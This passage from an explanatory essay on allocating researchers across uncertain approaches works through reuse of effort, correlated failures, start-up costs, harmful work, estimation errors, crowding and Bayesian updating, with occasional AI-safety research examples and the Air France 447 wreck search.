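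### Work that is useful even when the approach is wrong

Suppose the illness turns out to be an immune disorder. If the immune team would then want the antiviral team's patient samples and test animals, the antiviral work was not wasted. Let s be the fraction of an approach's value that survives when its target is false. The first-unit value becomes

[p + (1 − p)s] × f′(0)

Reuse helps unlikely approaches most. Gene therapy might need a new way of getting molecules into cells. If that method would keep 40% of the work's value whatever the cause turns out to be, gene therapy's discount rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46, which is higher than the 0.3 for an immune drug that produces nothing reusable. Reuse also makes the split more even. If s is 0.5 for all three approaches, the discounts are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.55, and under logarithmic returns the shares change from 60%, 30% and 10% to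 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%.

Christiano made this argument for prosaic AI. He gave it only a "reasonable chance" of more than 10%, but thought it very likely that any AGI people built would use many of the same techniques and pose some of the same safety problems. He didn't estimate s, the share of its value that the work keeps if the approach is wrong. If p is 0.1 and s is 0.3, safety work on prosaic AI keeps 37% of its full value, and knowing the design in advance could make the work at most 2.7 times as valuable, rather than 10 times. For an approach this unlikely, the discount depends mostly on s. One way to estimate s is to check how many old results people kept using in fields that changed approach.

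The formula overstates the surviving value if that value only adds to work others are already doing. Suppose each gene therapy researcher also does 0.4 of an antiviral researcher's work. This by-product is worth about 2.5 points if nobody else works on antivirals, but only 0.8 if seven people already do.

### When several approaches could succeed

The institute's illness has only one cause, but three designs for a bridge might all stand, or none. To tell the cases apart, ask whether proof that one approach works would lower your confidence in another. If it would not, the approaches are independent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

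1 − Π(1 − pᵢfᵢ(xᵢ))

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the approaches. If A has a 40% chance of success and B has 30%, the total is 58% and not 70%, because in 12% of cases both succeed and the second success adds nothing.

Effort on one approach is therefore worth less when another is likely to succeed. If a researcher raises A's chance of success by 2 points and the other approach has a 0.7 chance of failing, the total chance rises by 2 × 0.7, or 1.4 points. Reliability engineers use the same calculation to decide which component of a machine to improve. Rausand explains in the lecture slides *Component Importance* that when either of two independent components is enough, the gain from a small improvement to one is multiplied by the chance that the other fails. The same improvement therefore helps more on the stronger component, because the weaker one is more likely to fail.

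Independence also favors concentrating researchers on the leading approach. With saturating returns and a k of 0.1, if exactly one approach is right and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first 6.9 researchers belong on A. If the same probabilities are independent, the first 12.5 do. An independent B is a weaker hedge because it is often right when A is too, whereas if only one approach can be right, B is right only when A is bound to fail. For approaches with the same k, the corrected rule is to send the next researcher to the approach that would still be the most likely to be right if all the work planned on it so far had failed.

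If N attempts each fail independently with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − q^N. In one of Scherer's examples, each attempt has a 1% chance of success and costs $1,000, and success brings $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the attempts must run at once, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. Scherer warns that attempts may not be independent when a single organization launches them all and favors certain broad approaches.

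If approaches tend to fail together, having several can be little better than having one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is still 10%.

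A less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails independently of the existing one. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time. A second technique with the same failure rate adds nothing if it fails on the same occasions. If the second technique fails 30% of the time, but independently, both fail only 3% of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favor techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with the others', even if those techniques fail more often.

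They also checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities. Three techniques that train a model on feedback, whether from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor, are vulnerable to the same five conditions, which is a good reason not to count them as three separate chances of success. But the table shows only whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition, not how likely that condition is, so it can't be used to calculate the risk of techniques failing together.

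### When the solution needs every part

An antiviral cures nobody if it can't reach the infected tissue. If the institute needs both a drug and a way to deliver it, the chance of a cure is the chance of finding the drug multiplied by the chance of finding a way to deliver it. Two parts depend on each other like this when complete success on one would be worth nothing without the other.

*Science is a strong-link problem* distinguishes "weak-link" problems, like food safety, where the worst items determine overall quality, from "strong-link" problems, where the best ones do. Science as a whole may well be a strong-link problem, since a bad paper does little to spoil a good one, but a single program with several necessary parts is closer to a weak-link problem.

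Suppose the drug has an 80% chance of working and the delivery method has a 20% chance, so the chance of a cure is 16%. Raising the drug's chance by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to the chance of a cure, while raising the delivery method's chance by the same amount adds 0.8 points. Rausand concludes that when a system needs all its components, engineers should improve the weakest.

That rule assumes a researcher could improve either part equally, which may not be true. If one more person would add 5 percentage points to the drug's chance of success but only 1 to delivery's, the chance that both succeed would rise by 1.0 point if that person worked on the drug and 0.8 points if they worked on delivery, so they should work on the drug. The corrected rule is to work on the part whose own chance of success would rise most as a percentage of its current value, here 6.25% for the drug and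 5% for delivery.

When both parts are necessary and returns diminish, the best split usually puts most people on the slower part. Suppose twenty researchers face two saturating searches, one for a drug with a k of 0.2 and one for a delivery method with a k of 0.05. The best split is 7.5 on the drug and 12.5 on delivery, for a 36% chance of a cure. If the two searches were for alternative cures instead, all twenty should work on the faster one, for a 98% chance, but that split would give no chance of a cure if both parts were necessary.

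A part that looks hopeless may still deserve most of the effort, but only if the whole program is worth pursuing. If no amount of work could raise the chance of delivery above 1%, even a perfect drug would give at most a 1% chance of a cure, and the institute should probably study something else.

### Start-up costs

Spreading researchers thinly is also wasteful when an approach needs a fixed amount of setup before it can produce results. A first-year plan that consists of hiring people, buying equipment and learning methods is a warning sign. If an approach takes c researcher-years to set up, x researcher-years achieve only f(x − c), and nothing at all if x is c or less. As with S-shaped returns, the remedy is to compare whole plans, not only the effect of adding the next researcher.

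The table shows how a start-up cost for each approach changes the institute's chance of a cure with ten researchers and slowly falling returns.

| Start-up cost per approach | All ten on A | Best split between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 37.5% |
| 1 researcher-year | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| 2 researcher-years | 31.2% | 27% |

If each approach needs one researcher-year of preparation, a tenth of the staff, adding a second approach has almost no advantage, and it becomes a mistake if each needs two researcher-years.

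In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) estimated minimum sizes for research groups from the UK's 2008 assessment of university research. In most disciplines, average quality rose with group size up to a certain size and then rose more slowly or leveled off. They define critical mass as half that size. Above it, a new recruit adds more to a small or medium group than to a large one. The estimated critical mass is 6.2 people in applied mathematics, 12.7 in physics and 20.4 in medical sciences. In pure mathematics it is 2 or fewer, and in computer science three competing estimates range from 5.6 to 24.6.

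On those numbers the institute's ten researchers would be too few even for one approach, but the numbers count everyone a university submitted in a discipline, not just the people working on one approach. Good groups may also attract more staff, though Kenna and Berche argue that this is not the main cause of the pattern. A later paper, *Academic research groups* (2015), adds that good research is possible below critical mass. The figures are better evidence that disciplines differ than that any particular team is too small.

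### Work that can do harm

A wrong approach may do worse than waste effort. A gene therapy trial, for example, could injure patients who have no faulty gene. If a unit of work brings a gain g when the target is true and a harm h, in the same units, when it is false, its value is

p × g − (1 − p) × h

The work is worth doing only if p is above h/(g + h). If the gain g is 10 points, the harm h is 2 and the probability p is 0.1, the first researcher on gene therapy is worth −0.8 points. Multiplying the gain by its probability and ignoring the harm would give +1. The probability would have to be above one in six to justify starting.

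Harm also limits how far even a good approach should grow. Suppose each antiviral researcher does 3 points of harm if a virus is not the cause. The probability of that is 0.4, so the expected harm per researcher is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points. The ninth researcher adds an expected benefit of only 1.2, so the institute should stop at eight or nine however much money it has. Without harm, a funder with a fixed budget could always find some use for the last researcher, but here it may be better to leave the money unspent.

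AI safety research could do harm in this way if a method made a system look safe enough to release without making it safe. Some harms can occur even when the approach is right, because methods that make an AI system do what its operator wants also help operators who want bad things. Those harms must also be subtracted from the gain g.

*Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods, but opposes halting the research, partly because criminals could more easily misuse systems that lack safeguards. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the effect of alignment work on misuse risk as an empirical question. It says the work may be worthwhile even if it always raises that risk, depending on how large the increase is compared with the reduction in risk from misalignment. It also proposes looking for methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving operators fine control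 over a system's behavior.

Estimating h is harder than using it. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter guessed that ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained using a safety technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had sped up AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment. Someone replied that training on examples of good dialogue, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect. If so, most of the $10 billion does not belong in h, which should count only the harm that would not have happened anyway.

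A comment on *A note about differential technological development* points out that most of the claimed benefits of such work haven't happened yet, so people can argue for almost any net value and will tend to conclude that their own work is good. It would be sensible to get the estimate of h from someone who isn't doing the work.

### What wrong probabilities cost

All these corrections use p, which is itself a guess. Under logarithmic returns, the cost of a bad guess has an exact formula. Suppose the true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, but a funder believes q₁, q₂ and so on, and therefore gives each approach a share qᵢ of the total effort N. The expected value, leaving out constants, is

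Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢN) = ln N + Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

A funder with the right probabilities would get ln N + Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Subtracting the first from the second gives the loss:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Statisticians call this quantity the relative entropy. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, derive the same loss for a gambler who divides money among horses using the wrong probabilities, and for a population in which each type of organism survives in only one environment.

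Because D comes off ln N, a loss of D has the same effect as multiplying all the effort by e^(−D). Suppose the institute uses 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 when the truth is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then

D = 0.6 × ln(0.75) + 0.3 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.105

and e^(−0.105) is 0.90, so the mistake wastes about 10% of all effort. That is a modest price for halving the probabilities of two approaches out of three. Rivoire and Leibler also give the cost of not knowing which outcome will happen, even with perfect probabilities, as −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. For the institute this is 0.90, equivalent to losing 59% of its effort. Finding out the cause would be worth far more than refining the odds.

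The loss from small errors in the probabilities grows roughly with the square of the error, as it does for small errors in the split. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from B to A wastes 0.7% of the effort, and moving 10 points wastes 2.9%. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) finds the same pattern for repeated bets at nearly even odds.

Errors close to zero are the exception. In the next table, gene therapy's true probability is 10%, and the funder divides the remaining probability between A and B in the correct ratio of two to one.

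| Probability the funder gives gene therapy | Effort wasted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 13.5% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% |

The last row overstates the loss because it assumes no head start from earlier work. If each approach has a head start of one researcher-year, the loss is finite and depends on the size of the program. Leaving out gene therapy is then equivalent to losing less than a twentieth of a researcher in a program of ten, 14 researchers in a program of a hundred, and more than 300 in a program of a thousand.

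Giving an approach zero probability is a dangerous habit, even though it can be right to give it no researchers, as it often was for the small institute. A small funder who assigns zero probability loses almost nothing at first. But if the budget grows a hundredfold and the estimate stays at zero, the funder will keep adding people to crowded approaches instead of funding the excluded one.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

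Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is probably too high. Suppose three approaches are each worth exactly 3 points per researcher, and the institute's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the three estimates will average 3.85, because the approach that ranks first is usually one that was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Its usual sign is that funded projects fall short of their forecasts on average, even though nobody exaggerated. The shortfall is smaller when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed when they corrected some of their figures in 2007.

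The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar approaches, and to move noisier estimates further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and another article a year later both did this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the options as members of a common group. If the true values in the group have mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate's error has standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

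m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Adjusting estimates toward the average for similar approaches brings them closer together, which can affect whether to fund any approach and how much to concentrate the funding. The order stays the same if all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can change if some are noisier than others. Suppose similar approaches average 3 points with a standard deviation of 1. A well-studied approach with an estimate of 5 and a standard error of 1 is adjusted to 4. An untried approach with an estimate of 6 and a standard error of 2 is adjusted to 3.6, so the well-studied approach is the better choice.

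The correction also raises low estimates. An equally rough estimate of 1 point for an untried approach should rise to 2.6, so a single pessimistic guess is a weak reason to dismiss the approach.

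## Allowing for what other researchers do

The best split for an institute that works alone can be badly wrong when other people are studying the same illness. If they have already tested the most promising antivirals, the institute's first antiviral researcher will have only less promising ones left to test. The marginal return on an approach depends on the total effort everyone has put into it, not just the institute's.

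Suppose returns are saturating with a k of 0.1, and other laboratories have 20 researchers on antivirals (A), two on immune drugs (B) and none on gene therapy (C). Together, these laboratories have a 57% chance of finding a cure. If the institute ignores them, it puts 8.5 of its ten researchers on A and 1.5 on B, which raises that chance by 8 percentage points. Putting all ten on B would raise it by 15.5 points.

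Future work by others counts too. If another 20 people will join B whatever the institute does, the institute's own ten would add only 2 percentage points to the chance of an eventual cure by working on B, compared with 5 on A and 6 on C. They might still bring a cure forward, which these figures leave out. Others may also react to the institute's choice. If a rival laboratory sees the institute start on B and sends its next ten recruits to A instead, the institute has in effect added ten people to A.

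Funders call an approach neglected when few people work on it. Having few researchers is an advantage only when returns diminish, because the next researcher then contributes more than later ones would.

### A hundred times as many people

The economist Robin Hanson has used this reasoning to defend studying whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Critics objected that standard AI was a more likely future. Hanson replied, as Anders Sandberg recounts in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, that standard AI is probably not 100 times as likely, though perhaps 100 times as many people work on it.

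Whether that is enough depends on how fast marginal returns fall. If the marginal return is proportional to 1/z^b, where z is total effort, the next researcher should choose emulation as long as standard AI is less than 100^b times as likely. Under logarithmic returns (b = 1), which Hanson assumes, the limit is 100. Under the square-root law (b = 0.5), it is only 10. Someone who thinks standard AI is 30 times as likely should study emulation in the first case and standard AI in the second. Researchers should also repeat the comparison from time to time, because progress in standard AI makes it more likely and attracts more people.

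Hanson also makes the stronger claim that attention should be spread more evenly than the probabilities, because the first people to study a scenario make the fastest progress. If the probabilities are known and the scenarios are equally easy, this is right only when returns diminish faster than logarithmically. Under the square-root law, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities, so the likeliest scenario should get a share larger than its probability.

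Sandberg shared Hanson's intuition and was surprised when a simulation contradicted it. In the model, one of several scenarios comes true, and the payoff is the square root of the share of effort spent on it. With two scenarios and every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, an even split has an average payoff of 0.71. Putting all effort into the likelier scenario averages 0.75, splitting effort in proportion to the probabilities averages 0.80, and the best split averages 0.81.

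Sandberg then replaced the true probabilities with estimates that were partly noise. When the estimates were all noise, an even split was best. When they were half truth and half noise, the best split was in proportion to their squares, as with exact probabilities. By Sandberg's rough formula, a split more even than one proportional to the estimates was best only when they were less than about a quarter truth. Spending effort on better estimates first was surprisingly inefficient, because the gain over an even split was small.

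Sandberg still sides with Hanson, because there are very many possible futures and forecasting them has strongly diminishing returns. That is a reasonable case for spreading effort out if the probabilities really are that poor. The case that the next researcher should study emulation is more robust, since it depends on the ratio of headcounts rather than the ideal split.

### What is rational for each person

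Hanson also observed that thinkers tend to crowd onto a few popular topics. Kitcher shows how this can happen even if everyone is reasonable. The chemists who all chose crystallography failed to find their molecule's structure because only model building could have revealed it.

Kitcher compares two ways of distributing scientists. The individually rational distribution results when each scientist picks the option they rate highest. The community optimum is the distribution with the best chance of reaching their shared goal.

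One objection is that scientists can believe one theory and work on another, so there doesn't have to be a conflict. Kitcher replies that a scientist who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to develop a theory that is probably false. Working on it makes sense only for someone who takes other people's work into account and cares whether the community succeeds.

Kitcher's historical example is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher argues that geology was better off because they did, even if the evidence made it an unreasonable choice for each of them.

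The same reasoning applies to the story of phlogiston, with the evidence divided 0.51 to 0.49. Suppose it is worth u₁ if everyone has worked on the true theory, and −u₁ if everyone has worked on the false one. If the chemists divide and one theory overcomes its problems while the other fails to, the result is worth a smaller amount, u₂. If neither does, it is worth nothing. Let r be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. Provided there are enough chemists to give both theories a full trial, dividing them is better if

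r × u₂ > (0.51 − 0.49) × u₁

If u₂ is half of u₁, r only has to exceed 4%. If the evidence were at 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the right side would be 0.8 × u₁. Dividing could then never be better, because r × u₂ would be at most 0.5 × u₁.

### Prizes for the first discoverer

Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more chemists use it. The table assumes forty researchers, the institute's three approaches and saturating returns. It compares the split that prize-seekers would reach with the individually rational distribution and the community optimum (the best split).

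| How the forty are distributed | A / B / C | Chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Each joins the likeliest approach | 40 / 0 / 0 | 58.9% |
| Each maximizes their own chance of the prize | 30 / 10 / 0 | 76.0% |
| Best split | 21.6 / 14.7 / 3.7 | 79.3% |

Researchers' desire to win a prize closes most of the gap. Kitcher finds that when the methods' chances of success rise very quickly with effort, prize seekers divide themselves in close to the proportional split, provided the weaker method's prospects are not too low.

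They still crowd onto A, because each of them compares average returns instead of marginal ones. With 30 people on A and ten on B, moving one person from A to B would raise the chance of a cure by 0.7 percentage points, but that person's chance of the prize would fall from 1.90% to 1.82%. Most of a newcomer's chance of winning on A is taken from the people already there. Economists call this a congestion externality, and Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that it draws too much competing research into the problems with the highest returns.

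The philosopher Michael Strevens is more optimistic about competition. Under science's priority rule, the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he argues that this rule serves to divide researchers among programs in the way that most benefits society.

*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg 2011) explains that Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme that rewards scientists for what they add to their own project's chance of success. The priority rule sends more scientists to the project more likely to succeed, which is closer to the best division. That makes sense when several projects could succeed, because a second discovery of the same thing is worth little, and rewarding it in full would draw too many scientists to the weaker project.

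Prize seekers can also all stay on one approach because the other needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose the chance of success follows Kitcher's S-shaped curve and reaches its maximum, 60% for A and 30% for B, once twelve people work on the approach. If all forty researchers are on A, each has a 1.5% chance of the prize. Anyone who moved to B alone would have only a 0.6% chance, so nobody moves, and the chance of a cure stays at 60%.

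Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move several people at once. If three researchers moved to B together, each would have a 1.56% chance of the prize. Others would then gain by following them, until 27 researchers were on A and 13 on B. The chance of a cure would then be 90%.

Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, investigates how the priority rule might fall short of its potential. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the way news of discoveries spreads through a community undermines Strevens's account of the rule.

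Scientists may also crowd into the same approach for reasons unrelated to prizes. Baddeley (2013), in *Herding, social influence and expert opinion*, points out that experts facing uncertainty rely on rules of thumb, which can shift their beliefs toward those of others. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, models scientists who are reluctant to take research risks and finds that their herding is surprisingly hard to remove, although rewarding risky research had a small but significant effect.

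### When researchers cannot see each other

Kitcher and Strevens both assume that everyone knows how many people work on each project. Muldoon and Weisberg tested this assumption with a computer simulation of 500 scientists placed at random on a grid of 35 by 35 units that wrapped around at the edges. Distance on the grid represented how hard it was to communicate. The scientists chose between two projects with the same payoff and maximum chance of success, but one project needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist in turn counted the colleagues within a certain radius and joined the project where one more person seemed to add the most.

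When everyone could see everyone else, most scientists worked on the harder project, which was the best division for a group that size. When they could see only colleagues within a radius of 12 or less, the majority chose the easier project. A circle of radius 12 covers about 37% of the grid, so this happened even when scientists could see more than a third of their colleagues. Below a radius of 7, nobody worked on the harder project. The exact radii depend on how densely the scientists fill the grid.

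The scientists make this mistake because they count only the colleagues they can see. An easier project gives faster returns at first, so it looks better to anyone who thinks few people are working on either project. The obvious fix is to scale up the count, so someone who can see a third of the field should multiply by three.

Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that this would work, because people mostly know colleagues who do similar work, and few know how large their field is. But an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is still much better than leaving out two thirds of the field. Under logarithmic returns, that error makes the marginal return wrong by the same factor, which often leaves the ranking unchanged.

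In a second experiment, the scientists could see which project everyone had chosen but disagreed about how easy the projects were. The true values of the easiness parameter were 0.02 and 0.03, and the scientists' beliefs varied around them. With a standard deviation of 0.01, which is half the smaller value, only 2.5% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. Doubling the standard deviation raised this share to 7%. When the easier project's value was 0.06, the share reached nearly 12%.

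Disagreement about difficulty therefore did much less damage than ignorance of what others were doing, at least when estimates were as likely to be too high as too low. This is encouraging because it is easier to count how many researchers are working on each approach than to get them to agree on its difficulty. With only 50 scientists, however, even the smallest disagreement misplaced about 17% of them.

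### Do mavericks help?

If researchers tend to choose the same approaches, a community might benefit from members who deliberately avoid the popular ones. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a research topic as a landscape of 10,201 patches. Each patch is a very specific approach, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. The landscape is flat except for two hills.

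Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules that scientists might follow. Controls ignored everyone else and climbed when they found higher ground. Followers preferred nearby patches that others had already visited, and mavericks preferred patches that nobody had visited. The mavericks did far better than the rest. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers also raised the share of important patches the community explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon attributed this partly to mavericks leading followers to better ground. They concluded that a mixture of many followers and a few mavericks seems best, assuming that maverick research costs more.

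*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) identified errors in the program. On flat ground, controls stood still 98% of the time. Followers counted a patch of equal height as an improvement, so a lone follower went back and forth forever between the same two patches. The table shows how ten scientists of each kind did before and after the correction. Average times cover only the runs in which they found both peaks.

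| Ten scientists | Found both peaks, 2009 | Average steps | Found both peaks, 2015 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

After the correction, mavericks no longer helped followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the important patches without mavericks, and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The community's total still rose, but only because of what the mavericks themselves found.

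Alexander and colleagues distinguish coordination, where people work on different projects, from diversity, where people have different ways of choosing projects. They also tried a population in which everybody followed the same rule, moving away from any colleague who came too close. With 100 scientists, this population found both peaks in a median of 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks. The comparison is not quite fair, because the scientists in this population also had occasional insight into the direction of the nearest peak. Even so, the result shows that a community can spread out without any special type of person, as the institute does when it follows the equal-marginal-value rule.

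Whether scientists should copy each other's successes depends on whether a change that helps one scientist tends to help others, and nobody knows whether that is true in a real field. In another model, scientists held a set of 96 beliefs and changed one at a time. When helpful changes did tend to help others, copying reduced the average number of steps needed from about 995 to 253 in one version. When the value of a change depended unpredictably on a scientist's other beliefs, copying made no difference or did harm.

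The landscape models are weak evidence about how many people should work on an approach. In these models, a visit to a patch uses no resources, takes one step and reveals everything there, so the models don't represent how returns diminish as more people join an approach.

*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* also points out that the people who develop existing theories must invent the new ones, so if every researcher is on A, B or C, nobody is free to think of D. In its model, a theory's attraction is (n + 1)^α / (m + 1), where n is the number of people now working on it, m is the number of contributions so far, and α is how strongly researchers benefit from working together. If α is 1 and ten people each make one contribution a year, the attraction is 1 after one year but only 0.11 after ten. A new theory always has an attraction of 1. Scientists therefore gather around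 a theory, gradually leave for new ones as contributions to it accumulate, and then repeat the cycle.

### Taking the best marginal option

People in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, have argued about how an individual should use this kind of reasoning. In *we can do better than argmax*, Gavin and Jan object to ranking causes and putting everything into the top one. (Argmax is the mathematical function that picks the highest-scoring option.) They accept this approach for small additions, such as one more researcher, when people know all the options and the estimates are stable. They argue that when a whole community follows it, it leads to overcrowding, leaves nothing for finding new options and makes people change direction whenever two close estimates swap places. They know of people who lost years to such changes.

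One person choosing a job should usually choose the option where one more person adds the most, because their arrival barely changes the marginal returns. The career guide *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* recommends that readers do this by estimating what they would achieve under several assumptions about the future, weighting each estimate by the probability of its assumption, and choosing the plan with the highest total. It also recommends considering what would happen if everyone did the same.

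A commenter added that people should allow for the growth of the field, since one researcher among 300 seems more useful than one among 1,500. The researcher in the smaller field is five times as useful under logarithmic returns and 2.2 times as useful under the square-root law.

Whether the advice still holds for a group depends on how many people can join the best option before the next best is equally good. With 20 researchers on A, two on B and none on C, nine more can join B before C is equally good. If fewer than nine people will act on the same information, they should all choose B.

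Now suppose ten institutes, each with ten researchers, see those headcounts at the same time. Each concludes that its ten should work on B, and each would be right if it were the only one adding researchers. That leaves 102 people on B and none on C, with an 82% chance of a cure. If each institute had ignored the headcounts and used the split for an institute working alone, the chance would have been nearly 85%. The best division of the hundred newcomers is 29 to A, 40 to B and 31 to C, which gives almost 99%. Christiano's disagreement with a reader came from the same difference between adding one researcher and adding a whole group.

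Gavin and Jan suggest the community use "softmax" instead, which gives every option some weight and better options more. If x is an option's score, its weight is proportional to e^(x/T), where T is called the temperature. A high temperature splits the weight almost evenly, and a low one gives almost all of it to the top option. They would start with a high temperature and lower it as people learn more.

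This is a reasonable way to keep some effort on every option, but it doesn't determine how much effort the institute should give each one. With the original first-unit values of 6, 3 and 1 points, a temperature of 2 gives A 77% of the effort, and a temperature of 10 gives it 43%. When returns to effort saturate, the best split gives A everything with five researchers and 54% with forty, so the right temperature would depend on the number of researchers. Critics of the post preferred what Gavin and Jan call "enlightened argmax", which accounts for crowding and personal fit before choosing. In theory that is the right method, and the equal-marginal-value rule is one version of it. Gavin and Jan object that people can't do the calculation well and so copy the ranking of a few central organizations.

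People who must act at the same time and can't talk to each other can each calculate the best split for the group, then choose an approach at random in those proportions. If each of the hundred newcomers chooses A with a probability of 29%, B with 40% and C with 31%, the number on each approach will vary by about five. On average, the result is less than a fifth of a percentage point worse than with the best split.

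Published headcounts would correct the error in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, in which scientists overlooked colleagues they couldn't see. They would not solve the problem of the ten institutes, which all had accurate figures already. To solve that problem, people need to publish what they intend to do next, or choose in turn so that each can see the previous choices. A coordinator is most useful when an approach needs a critical mass, because one person won't start work that needs a team, whatever the headcount. A funder can offer to pay for the whole team if enough people accept.

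The comments under the argmax post also show why it matters whose effort people count. One reader feared that others would take the post as a reason for fewer people to work on AI alignment. Another commenter thought that too few people worldwide worked on it, but too large a fraction of effective altruists did. The marginal return to alignment work depends on the world's total effort, not on how much of it comes from one group. A movement that supplies a small part of that total may therefore be right to put all its people on one problem, just as the institute was right to put all ten of its researchers on B.

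## Changing the split as results come in

Suppose the institute spends ten researcher-years at the best split for saturating returns, with 8.5 on antivirals (A), 1.5 on immune drugs (B) and none on gene therapy (C), and finds no cure. If a virus is the cause, the institute had a 42.9% chance of missing the cure. If the immune system is the cause, that chance was 85.8%. If a faulty gene is the cause, the institute was certain to fail, because nobody was working on gene therapy.

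Bayes' rule multiplies each target probability by the chance of failing if that target is true, then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ(1 − fᵢ(xᵢ)) / Σ pⱼ(1 − fⱼ(xⱼ))

For A, 0.6 × 0.429 is 0.257. For B, 0.3 × 0.858 is also 0.257, and C stays at 0.1. The sum, 0.615, is the chance of failure the institute would have estimated at the start. Dividing each number by this sum changes the target probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The virus (A) is now only as likely as B, and the faulty gene (C) has become more likely although nobody studied it.

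### Why the searched approaches stay level

A and B end up equal because of how the institute chose its split. With saturating returns, the best split gives A and B the same marginal return, p·k·e^(−kx). Since k is the same for both, p·e^(−kx) is also the same. This is the target's probability times the chance of missing the cure, which is the product Bayes' rule uses to update that probability.

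Koopman's submarine hunters were in the same position. Hong (2022) proves in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* that, with saturating returns, after an unsuccessful search along the best plan, the object is equally likely to be at any point the searcher has covered and less likely to be at any other point.

A funder following the best plan therefore has nothing to revise when the work fails. The plan for eleven researcher-years already divided the eleventh equally between A and B, which is still the right choice now that they are equally likely. The best plan also scheduled gene therapy to start after about 29 researcher-years, when all three probabilities would have reached one third. As Hong notes, the plan is also safe against a sudden budget cut, because it gives the highest possible chance of success at every moment.

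The plan should change after other news, such as a blood test pointing to a virus or a discovery that makes antivirals easier to find. It should also change if the initial split was poor. For example, if all ten researcher-years had gone to A, the probabilities after failure would be 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and the next three researcher-years should all go to B.

The probabilities stay level only if an approach that is right has the same chance of success in every year of work. When a problem's difficulty is unknown, as in the box and Pareto models, each failed year also lowers the chance that the next one succeeds. In the Pareto model with α at 1 and a head start of five researcher-years on each approach, the best split of ten more is 6.7 on A and 3.3 on B. If those ten years fail, the probabilities become 0.48, 0.34 and 0.19, so a virus is still the most likely cause. But the next year on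 A would have only a 7.9% chance of success if the cause is a virus, compared with 10.8% for B if the cause is immune. Multiplying each figure by the probability of that cause gives an overall chance of success of about 4% for both. The best plan keeps the current chance of success per unit of effort equal across approaches.

### A search that could not have succeeded

These updates are only as accurate as the estimated chance that the failed work would have succeeded. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Four searches failed to locate the wreck. French investigators then asked a team of search analysts to map where it might be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team made the map.

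The wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. The analysts combined three guesses about where in that circle it was, with 35% of the weight on a guess that all places were equally likely, 35% on one based on nine earlier accidents, and 30% on one based on tracing floating bodies back to where they might have entered the water. They then reduced each place's probability according to how likely the failed searches were to have found a wreck there. They assumed that the sonar searches had a 90% chance of detecting the wreck, so a place that sonar had covered kept a tenth of its probability.

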